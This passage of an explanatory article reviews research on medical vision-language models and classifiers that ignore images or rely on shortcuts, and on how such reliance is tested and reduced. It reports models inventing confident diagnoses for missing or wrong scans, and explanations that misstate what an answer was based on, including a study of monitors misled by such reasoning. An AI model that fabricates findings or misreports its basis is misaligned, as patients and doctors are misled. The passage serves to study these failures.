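In a hospital, a program might send the scan to the model automatically. It takes a standard request such as "Interpret this chest X-ray", adds the patient's age and sex, and fetches the image from the archive. If the fetch fails and the program doesn't check, the model receives the request and the patient's details without the scan. Vohra lists other ways this could happen, such as a patient record that arrives without its scan, or an AI agent that passes only the description of the patient to the next model. In an interview for Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi warned that if a few files in a large batch are corrupt or missing, a model may not report it.

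An ordinary software fault usually produces an error message or an empty field. In a mirage, the model returns a report in the expected format, and the doctor who reads it may have no way of knowing that the scan was missing. Suppose a hospital sends 200,000 scans a year to a model and one in 10,000 is lost. The model would receive 20 requests without a scan, and at a mirage rate of 60%, it would return ordinary-looking reports for 12 of them.

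A false normal report may be more dangerous than a false report of disease, which would often lead to another test that could expose the mistake. A normal result gives nobody a reason to look again. GPT-5's sample report was falsely normal. If the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung got lost, the patient could receive a report like this and go home.

A program can catch a missing file by checking that the image arrived before asking the model for a diagnosis. This check won't catch a file that is blank or belongs to another patient. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten openly available models on questions paired with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated one. Before any extra training, the models answered as if they had the right image between 45% and 88% of the time. Another patient's chest X-ray is the hardest of these to notice because it may not conflict with the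 question.

None of these studies documents a real patient who received a report on a scan that the model never had. Asadi and colleagues, Vohra, and Ahmed and colleagues all base their accounts of the danger on experiments. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because to find one, a hospital would have to compare its reports with a record of which images reached the model.

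## Why training lets a model ignore the image, and how that can be changed

Developers train a vision-language model on many questions, each paired with an image and the correct answer. The model gives every possible answer a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the correct one. This procedure doesn't check whether the probability came from the image or from the wording of the question. In the theoretical part of their work on mirages, Ahmed and colleagues calculate that a model can lose very little by ignoring the image.

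### The cost of ignoring the image

Let *V* be the image, *Q* the question and *A* the correct answer. The training loss is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> p(A | Q, V), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits if this probability is always 100%, and 1 bit if it is always 50%.

The lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer when the model has both the question and the image. A model reaches it by giving each answer its true probability, since any other choice raises the average. By the same argument, the best model that ignores the image reaches H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains with the question alone. The difference between the two is

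H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the model has the question.

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question, so that a perfect reader of images has a loss of zero. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best text-only model gives each a probability of 50% and loses 1 bit per question. If 90% of the answers are "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and its average loss is

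−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The reward for learning to read the image is then less than half as large, even though the image is still enough to determine the answer in every case. If the answer is always "yes", the reward is zero.

The answers have to be balanced for each question, not just across the dataset. If half the questions always have the answer "yes" and the other half always have the answer "no", the dataset looks balanced overall, but a model that ignores the images can still reach a loss of zero. Goyal and colleagues address this problem by pairing each question with a second photograph that changes the answer.

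Ahmed and colleagues prove the formula for a model flexible enough to learn any set of probabilities. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that training produces a text-only model. Unless the image adds no information, a model that reads it still has a lower loss, if only slightly. They hypothesize that training might not reach that model because the language part has learned from so much text that it quickly answers whatever it can from the question, which leaves few errors for the image part to learn from.

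The gain in accuracy from adding images is a rough measure of how much they matter in practice. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, from 61% to 74% on ReXVQA, and only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM. The small gain on MedXpertQA-MM may be due more to these five models than to the questions, because Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images there.

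### Replies that training never scores

Their second result is that two models can behave identically on all the training data, and so have the same loss, even if one reports that an image is missing and the other invents a diagnosis. This is possible because every question in an ordinary training set comes with its own image, so the loss never scores a reply to a question whose image is missing or wrong. Developers can add other kinds of training, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-5 for reporting that it couldn't do a task.

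What the model does when the image is missing is an assumption. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages its answers over the images that are likely to go with the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∑<sub>v</sub> p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q),

where p̂(v | q) is the probability, according to the model, that question *q* comes with image *v*. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as if it had received that kind. This would fit Vohra's finding that GPT-5.4 usually diagnosed sarcoidosis when the prompt described a young Black man and the chest X-ray was missing. But a model that went straight from the words to the diagnosis, with no imagined X-ray in between, could give the same answers.

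One experiment supports the view that ordinary training doesn't teach models to notice a missing image. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, on more questions with the correct images, and its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. Most of the training answers were only a few words long, which may explain part of the rise, because telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%.

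### Two cues in one image

Similar reasoning applies to an image classifier, which receives no question, when one image contains two cues. Suppose the scanner and the visible signs of disease each predict the label perfectly in the training data. A network that uses only the scanner and one that uses only the signs of disease both reach a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't favour either.

The network then learns whichever cue is easier. When several features predict the label, networks tend to settle on simple ones, such as a watermark or a background texture (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). Many of the COVID-19 datasets of 2020 were close to this extreme case.

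When neither cue is perfect, a network can lower its loss by using both. In the two-hospital example, 21% of the patients are ill, which leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty about whether each patient is ill. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.56 bits. A network that detected the disease perfectly would gain nothing from knowing the hospital, but one that sometimes misses the disease can. Collecting more images from the same two hospitals in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

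### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, adds the cases that ordinary training leaves out. In the first of its two stages, the model learns to match a question to the right one of five images or sets of images. In the second, each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its own image, with a black image, with a wrong image of the same kind, and with an image from a different field. The model is trained to answer correctly when the question has its own image and to refuse in the other three cases.

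The theory offers only limited support for the first stage. The researchers prove that adding one version of the matching task to the ordinary loss prevents a model that ignores the image from being the best solution. But their first result shows that the ordinary loss already does this whenever the image adds information, so the matching task only increases the penalty for ignoring it. The proof also doesn't cover the version they used in practice. When they tried the version it does cover, the mirage rate hardly changed.

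The researchers applied TIDE to ten openly available models, training some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate for blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The drawback was false refusals, in which the model declines to answer although it has the right image. Across four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%.

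The average results for those four versions show where errors remained.

| Measure | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on images from a different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False refusals on correct images | 2.6% | 14.8% |

TIDE helped least when the wrong image was the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The remaining errors were most common on ReXVQA and the other chest X-ray questions. Some of these cases are hard for people too. Two human reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 replies about wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 about black images.

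The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a version of another model, InternVL3-8B. That version also refused 44.3% of the questions shown with the correct image, and its accuracy on questions with correct images fell from 53% to 36%. A mirage rate therefore means little without the rate of false refusals. Developers can adjust the balance between the two rates after training by making the first word of the refusal more or less likely. In one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, making that word less likely reduced false refusals from 29% to 10% on a separate set of questions, while the mirage rate rose from 6% to 10%.

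The second stage seems to do most of the work. In the same version and on the same questions, using only the second stage gave an almost identical mirage rate, with fewer false refusals (22%) and more correct answers. The choice of training examples mattered a great deal:

- With correct and black images only, the model stopped producing mirages on black images but still produced them on 92% of wrong images.
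- With correct images and unanswerable questions, its mirage rate was 77%, so learning to refuse in general wasn't enough.
- With all four kinds of example, the rate was 6%.

This suggests that a model learns to reject the kinds of bad input included in its training. The main test used those same kinds, so results might be worse in a hospital. On MMStar, an outside benchmark for which the researchers made the wrong images differently, the mirage rate still fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. However, the researchers used a black image to stand for a missing one, so the tests don't show what a trained model does when it receives no image.

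GPT-5.5 judged which replies were mirages. In a check, it labeled more replies as mirages than human reviewers did, so the true rates are probably lower, both before and after training.

### Checking the image before releasing an answer

A hospital that uses a commercial model can't retrain it, because it doesn't have the necessary access. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes checking at run time whether the image fits the question, and withholding the answer if it doesn't.

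The method uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. CLIP divides the image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the method measures how similar the question is to the ten patches that match it best. If the image is relevant, this similarity should rise in the later layers. Half the weight in the final score goes to the overall similarity between image and question, and half to three measures of the patches. The method needs no training on examples of mirages. A larger version of the detector adds a test for blank images and the vision-language model's own output on whether the image fits.

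Miah and colleagues report a mirage rate of 7.5% for the basic method and 5.9% to 7.2% for the larger version, across 14 models. These figures aren't comparable with TIDE's, because they are shares of all inputs, a quarter of which had the correct image. Counting only inputs with blank or wrong images, the rates are 10.0% and 7.9% to 9.6%. The larger version adds about 6% to the time needed to answer.

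This approach is also poor at detecting when an X-ray belongs to another patient. On ReXVQA, the basic score distinguished correct X-rays from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.497). The larger detector, when trained without ReXVQA, failed to flag about a third of that dataset's blank and wrong images. A simpler safeguard against mixed-up patients is to compare the patient identifier in the image file with the one in the request.

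Ahmed and colleagues compared training with run-time checks on one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Mirages | False refusals | Correct answers with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Image-matching check | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Instruction to decline if the image doesn't fit | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |

The image-matching check uses SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. It prevented mirages as well as training did but left fewer correct answers, because it can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. On other models, training usually did better. At the same rate of false refusals, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the check had clearly fewer in one.

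Another run-time check uses Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes, which read a model's internal activations. When Ahmed and colleagues used the probes to block answers, 13.1% of the blank and wrong images still led to mirages, compared with 6.4% after the second stage of TIDE alone. But Ben-Levi and colleagues designed the probes to study mirages and didn't present them as a finished safeguard.

### Training classifiers to rely less on a shortcut

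The most direct remedy for classifiers is to balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. Developers can collect images of ill and healthy patients from the same hospitals, or show the network rare combinations of cue and diagnosis more often during training.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested the second option on chest X-rays. They selected training images in which the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs 95% of the time, then reversed the link in the test images. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46, and one trained with the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis repeated had an AUC of 0.84. Repetition works only if the training data includes rare combinations, which it would not if every COVID-19 patient came from one hospital and every other patient from another.

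Edited images can supply combinations missing from the training data. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers used a generative model to redraw X-rays as if the beam had come from the other direction, then added them to the training data. Classifiers trained with these images relied less on the beam's direction and detected fluid around the lungs as well as before.

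Cropping or masking removes cues outside the relevant anatomy. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses masks only during training. It penalises the network for attending more to the area outside the lungs than to the lungs, and for depending too heavily on any one of brightness, texture or shape. The F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

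This is weak evidence that the network relies less on shortcuts, because the test images came from the same mixed collection of COVID-19 X-rays as the training images. The researchers also describe making altered copies of images before splitting the collection, so copies of one X-ray may be in both the training and test sets. Focusing on the lungs also doesn't hide which collection an X-ray came from.

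Group-robust training changes the loss that training minimises. Developers divide patients into groups by diagnosis and cue, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. The best-known method, Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, so good results on patients with a drain can't offset poor results on those without one. A simpler method retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of patients from each group.

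Both methods need to know which patients have the cue, and Delzer and Bender found that this information is often unavailable or unreliable. Small groups are another problem. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes how training on a small dataset can end up concentrating on one difficult group, and one group in its data had only five scans. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of difference between training and test data but not others.

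Adversarial removal tries to delete the cue from the network's embedding. A second network learns to predict the cue from the embedding, and the first is trained to diagnose the disease while making that prediction fail. In Müller and Berens' test with the link between sex and disease reversed, adversarial removal gave an AUC of 0.64, well below the 0.84 from repeating rare combinations. A third method combined repetition with a penalty for mixing information about sex and disease. It left sex almost unrecognisable in the part of the embedding used for diagnosis, but its AUC was 0.85, only slightly better than repetition alone.

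### Chest drains and the cost of removing a cue

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) compared several of these remedies on the chest-drain shortcut. In three quarters of their training images, the drain pointed to the right answer. They tested the networks separately on cases where it did and cases where it didn't. The table gives the AUCs.

| Method | Drain points to the right answer | Drain points to the wrong answer |
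|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Recalibrating each group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalibration, their own method, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its scores separately for patients with and without a drain. Suppose 75% of the training patients with drains had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. Training makes the network raise the first group's scores and lower the second's. To undo this, the developer converts each score to odds, then divides the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for the others. A score of 75% for a patient with a drain becomes 50%, and a score of 50% for a patient without one becomes 75%, so the untreated patient now ranks higher.

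The improvement shows that the network had learned to detect signs of the disease as well as the drain. But the test set had only 100 images, and the method works only if a person or another model records whether each new patient has a drain. The method can also overcorrect. With two medical foundation models, recalibrated scores were more accurate when the drain suggested the wrong answer than when it suggested the right one.

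Every remedy in the table reduces accuracy on the cases where the drain helped. That loss is worthwhile for software meant to find untreated patients, but it may not be when the cue carries real clinical information, as a patient's age does for heart disease. Kina and Petersen warn that forcing a network to discard everything linked to a shortcut can also make it discard signs of the disease.

Correcting for prevalence can also make a model's probabilities wrong for individual hospitals. In the earlier example, a shadow on an image meant an 87% probability of illness at Hospital A and 17% at Hospital B. If a developer recalibrated the model to the hospitals' combined prevalence of 21%, the same shadow would mean 73% at either one, which is too low for A and far too high for B. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can convert the 73% back to the correct figure. Similarly, if adversarial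 training has removed age from the embedding, a developer can supply it from the patient's record, so that a doctor can see the model is using it.

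## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

After developers have balanced the data, retrained a model or added a run-time check, they still need to test whether the model's answers depend on the disease in the image. The table lists the usual tests, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | How much of a benchmark's score needs no image | How any other model uses the image |
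| Image-removed test | How often this model is right without the image | Whether it uses the image when it has one |
| External test | Whether the score holds at another hospital | Cues that both hospitals share, such as chest drains |
| Matched test set | Whether the score holds once known cues stop helping | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Hiding a region | Whether answers depend on that region | Evidence elsewhere, and the effect of the black patch itself |
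| Image-swap test | Whether answers follow the label of the new image | Whether they follow the disease or something that comes with it |
| Editing one finding | Whether answers follow that finding | Anything else the edit changed by accident |

Removing the image gives only weak evidence of whether a model uses it. In an audit of eight openly available systems, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three vision-language models that do use X-rays then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Gemma-4-26B often declined, usually with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The three models kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers because "no" had been the right answer to those questions. On a benchmark where every finding was present,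 the same models would have scored zero and appeared to depend on the image completely.

External tests can mislead too. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The average AUC of one network, a DenseNet, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. The network passed by that measure, but with the thresholds set at the NIH, its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, or one case in 121. It still ranked edema patients well, with an AUC above 0.82, but neither AUC nor sensitivity shows what the network was relying on.

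Matched test sets, like the one on which the hip fracture model performed no better than chance, are more specific because they remove a chosen cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar test for collapsed lungs, in which classifiers performed worse when the researchers left out images with chest drains. A metadata-only baseline is also useful alongside these tests.

### Two kinds of swap

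Gu and colleagues' picture replacements were a small image-swap test. The chest X-ray audit included a much larger one that controlled the label of the new image. It had 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of them, the finding was present and radiologists had marked it with a box. Another 1,400 were split fairly evenly between present and absent findings, and the remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

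For each of the 1,852 questions about a finding, the researchers exchanged the X-ray twice. The same-label swap used another patient with the same answer, for example one patient with pneumonia in place of another. The opposite-label swap used a patient with the opposite answer. They then looked only at questions that the system had originally answered correctly, and calculated two percentages:

- UAR, the unrelated-image answer rate, is the share of correct answers that stayed the same after a same-label swap.
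- OFR, the opposite-label flip rate, is the share of correct answers that changed after an opposite-label swap.

A perfect reader would score 100 on both. Neither means much alone. A system that never changes its answer has a UAR of 100, and one that always changes it has an OFR of 100. The researchers therefore combine them into the swap specificity premium:

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

The bracketed term is how often answers change when they shouldn't. For Gemma-4-26B, the UAR is 77.7 and the OFR is 53.6, so the SSP is 53.6 − (100 − 77.7) = 31.3. The published figure is 30.9 because it covers only the cases that Gemma answered under both swaps. A system that changed half of its answers at random would have a UAR and an OFR of 50, and an SSP of zero.

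| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% | 53.0% |
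| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| RAD-DINO classifier, image only | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2% | 66.0% |

(The RAD-DINO classifier can't read questions, so its two accuracies leave out the report sentences.)

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The other three vision-language models and the image-only classifier changed their answers more often when the label changed. But when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, they still repeated 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. All eight systems fell into the same categories on a second set of 1,380 questions from Stanford.

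The text-only MedGemma scored 55.3% overall, above two of the five models that had the X-rays. It scored 91.8% where every finding was present, better than Gemma-4-26B, because it answered "yes" to almost everything. On the questions that need the X-ray, all three vision-language models that followed the label beat it, with Gemma-4-26B ahead by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. So most of the vision-language models in the audit used the image, though the overall accuracies don't show which ones.

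### Ignoring an X-ray and misreading it

A model could have an OFR near 50 without ever ignoring an image, so that score doesn't prove that the model ignores the image half the time. Suppose a model bases every answer on the X-ray but answers "yes" too readily, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40%. On 100 X-rays with a finding and 100 without, it is right 90 + 40 = 130 times.

After a same-label swap, the model is right again on 90% of the 90 questions it correctly answered "yes" (81) and 40% of the 40 it correctly answered "no" (16). Its UAR is 97/130, or 75. After an opposite-label swap, the 90 questions come with X-rays that don't show the finding, and the model correctly switches to "no" on 40% of them (36). The other 40 come with X-rays that do show it, and the model correctly switches to "yes" on 90% of them (also 36). Its OFR is 72/130, or 55, and its SSP is 30. These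 figures are very close to Gemma's.

The SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, calculated on the replacement X-rays (in this example, 90 + 40 − 100 = 30). A high SSP shows that a model uses the image, but a middling SSP could mean that the model ignores some images or that it misreads them.

The audit shows signs of both. In a comparison with radiologists, the systems that used the image answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding, much like the invented model. After an opposite-label swap, they changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). But for atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%, so they were giving nearly the same answer for every patient.

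Two radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86% and 82%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists saw sharper images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224, which gave them some advantage. On another set of 80 cases, all with the finding present, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always saying "yes". Beating radiologists means very little if every case in the test has the finding.

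A swap also can't show which part of the new X-ray changed the answer. A patient with fluid around the lungs is more likely to have a tube or to be lying in bed, and a model could rely on those instead. The researchers repeated the analysis on 680 questions where both replacement X-rays were taken from the same direction as the original. The SSP of the four systems that used the image stayed clearly positive, from 16 to 34, so the direction of the beam doesn't explain the result. The researchers did not match the X-rays for tubes or other diseases.

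Swap tests are much harder to interpret when nobody has checked the answer for the new image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with very similar ones and report that accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They chose replacements with a different recorded answer, but that answer may belong to a different question. A scan with the answer "no" to a question about a fracture could still show fluid. Similarity in the training pairs they made this way reached 1.00, so some replacements may have been the same picture. An unchanged answer would then be correct, and the small drop would be weak evidence about whether the models use the images.

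Their work also shows why testers should compare final answers, not whole replies. When the researchers scrambled the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same final answer to 52% of the questions, but the same full reply, word for word, to only 0.3%. Comparing whole replies would make the model seem extremely sensitive to the image.

### Hiding the marked region

The audit hid only the area inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, whereas masking studies of classifiers, such as the one by Sourget and colleagues, hide whole organs. To control for the effect of the black rectangle, the researchers also hid a region of equal size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image area on the other side of the chest. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

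| System | Marked region hidden | Equal region hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

For all four models, hiding the marked region affected answers more than hiding another region, although the difference was small for Qwen. Most of the models' correct answers stayed the same without the marked region, but so did most of the radiologists'. When the radiologists read the masked X-rays, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other changed 13%. The researchers had told them to judge from the rest of the image if a rectangle covered what they needed, and there was often something left to see. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, and one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did.

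The RAD-DINO classifier had the highest SSP and was the least affected by the mask. It may use signs of disease or shortcuts that lie outside the box, and hiding the box can't distinguish between them.

The researchers also checked whether a model's confidence could show which answers depended on the marked region. Average confidence was lower for correct answers that changed when the region was masked than for correct answers that stayed the same. For Qwen, the averages were 82% and 94%. A likely reason is that less confident answers are easier to change. A doctor can't use high confidence as a sign that the model used the right part of the image.

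### Editing one finding into an X-ray

A cleaner experiment would keep the patient, the scanner and the tubes the same and change only the disease. Cooke and colleagues attempted this with an editing tool they built, RoentMod. It takes a real X-ray and a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass", and redraws the X-ray with that finding. A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they were visible in only 76% and 70% of cases.

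They then edited X-rays of patients with no findings and measured how much four existing models' scores rose for diseases they had not added. ElixrB, a foundation model, raised its scores for pneumonia and edema by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for everything else by 20 to 58 points.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another. For some pairs, the edits don't isolate one disease well enough to show this. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the X-rays edited to show some other disease, and in 92% of those edited to show edema, so a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart was often correct. The conclusion is safer for pairs such as edema and hernia, which have no medical reason to appear together.

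The edited images were also useful for training. A network trained on real and edited NIH images usually did better than a similar one trained on real images alone. On Spanish X-rays, its AUC was 0.90 instead of 0.78 for hernia, but 0.83 instead of 0.84 for a lung mass. However, each edited image had only one added disease, and the network learned from them to underrate a disease when another was present.

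### Changing how much a classifier knows about age

Age and race are hard to edit in an image without changing other features, so Brown, Tomasev and colleagues changed the network instead (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, 2023). They gave a classifier a second task, predicting the patient's age, and strengthened or reversed the training signal from that task. This produced 125 versions of a network for detecting fluid around the lungs, which ranged from encoding age strongly to barely encoding it.

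For each version of the network, the researchers measured how much error rates differed between younger and older patients. If the differences shrink as the network encodes less about age, the encoded age is probably causing them. The researchers count the use of age as a shortcut only when it doesn't considerably improve the diagnosis, which allows for diseases where age is real evidence.

The correlation between how strongly networks encoded age and how unequal their error rates were was 0.22 on the original data. When the researchers removed patients so that those with fluid were on average about 11 years older than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, there was no significant correlation. With a network for detecting an enlarged heart on another dataset, the correlation for race was 0.47. This is more direct evidence that a diagnostic network uses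 race than showing that it can predict race.

The experiment also shows that how well a network encodes age reveals little, on its own, about how much its error rate depends on age. Brown and colleagues compared networks that could predict age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

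For a skin model that detected acne less well in older patients, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant, so the researchers looked for other causes. They counted a correlation of 0.22 as a shortcut, and I would not put much weight on such a small difference. The method also requires someone to name the attribute in advance and retrain the network many times, so a hospital cannot use it to test a commercial product. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit, includes several kinds of shortcut test for the embeddings of medical image models.

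### Heat maps

Developers often show a saliency map beside a prediction. This is a heat map meant to show doctors which parts of the image influenced the model. It can help reveal a problem. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), maps for a skin model highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which have no medical meaning. But the paper warns that a map centred on the lesion doesn't show that the model has learned anything clinically meaningful.

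Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps made with Grad-CAM can warn of errors. Grad-CAM is a common method that highlights the image regions contributing most to a prediction. On 520 findings at Stanford, the map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for a DenseNet and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time.

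The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this could tell correct alarms from false ones. On the NIH images, the AUC was 0.48 for the DenseNet and 0.52 for the transformer, about as good as guessing. The distance between the model's score and its threshold did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to an error detector based on the scores never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. For the DenseNet, adding them made the detector worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

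Measuring how much a map concentrates on the chest is crude, since a map over the wrong lung would pass, and a finer measure might do better. But these maps had already passed a well-known check that some methods fail, in which researchers randomise a network's weights to see whether its maps change. A map that passes this check depends on what the network learned, but it may still not help a doctor spot a mistake.

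### Written reasoning

A vision-language model can explain its answer in words, which seems more informative than highlighting part of the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, with the right image and with a random one from the same benchmark. In 38% to 43% of cases, the model's explanation made a specific claim about what the image showed, but its final answer stayed the same when the image was swapped.

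The researchers call this hallucinated visual reasoning, but their evidence doesn't fully support that claim. One of their questions is whether the liver is normal, and a random replacement may well show another normal liver. It is also not certain which images the models were given. The later paper on similar images, by a team including the same three researchers, reports identical accuracies but describes the altered images as the originals, cut into squares and shuffled. The 38% to 43% is best taken as an upper limit on how often the descriptions had no basis in the image.

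Stronger evidence comes from outside medicine, in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026). The study used maths problems contained entirely in an image and added a misleading line of text, such as a professor's supposed answer. The models often followed the text. A second model then read their reasoning and judged whether the text or the image had driven the answer. It had particular trouble judging models trained to reason at length, because they worked the false hint into what read like a careful analysis of the image.

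A written report makes many claims about an image, any of which might not depend on it. The swap tests described here cover only short answers. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether each clinical phrase in a reply relates to evidence in the image.

### Unnatural inputs

All of the stronger tests alter the model's input, so its answer may change because the input is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. This is a serious objection to tests that use noise, photographs or black rectangles. Hiding a second region for comparison only partly addresses it, because a rectangle over the heart may make the image more unusual than one over a shoulder.

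The objection that interventions give the model unfamiliar input is much weaker for swaps, although the audit's warning covers them too. "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" is an ordinary question to ask about any patient's X-ray. Swaps become unnatural when the question includes a long clinical history. If the new scan contradicts the history, a model that sticks to the history may be reasoning sensibly, since a doctor would suspect a mix-up. Testers can avoid this by leaving the history out or by choosing two images that both fit it.

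Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited X-rays can contain traces of the editing software that no radiologist would notice. One control is to run an X-ray through the same software without adding a disease and check whether the model's scores change. Another is to use pairs of real X-rays taken before and after a patient developed a disease. For a different purpose, Cooke and colleagues found 3,261 pairs of NIH X-rays in which a patient had no finding at first and developed one within two years. These contain no editing traces, but a patient who has become ill may also have a new tube or be lying in bed. Because the edited and real pairs have different flaws, a model whose scores change with the disease in both is probably detecting the disease.

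## Changing benchmarks, study reports and device approval

Swap tests take a lot of work because someone has to know the right answer for every new image. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a less laborious fix for existing benchmarks. Researchers first run every model in a comparison on the whole test without the images. They then delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and score all the models with images on the remaining questions.

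They tried it with three models on three benchmarks. The last three columns show accuracy with images, before and after the deletions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
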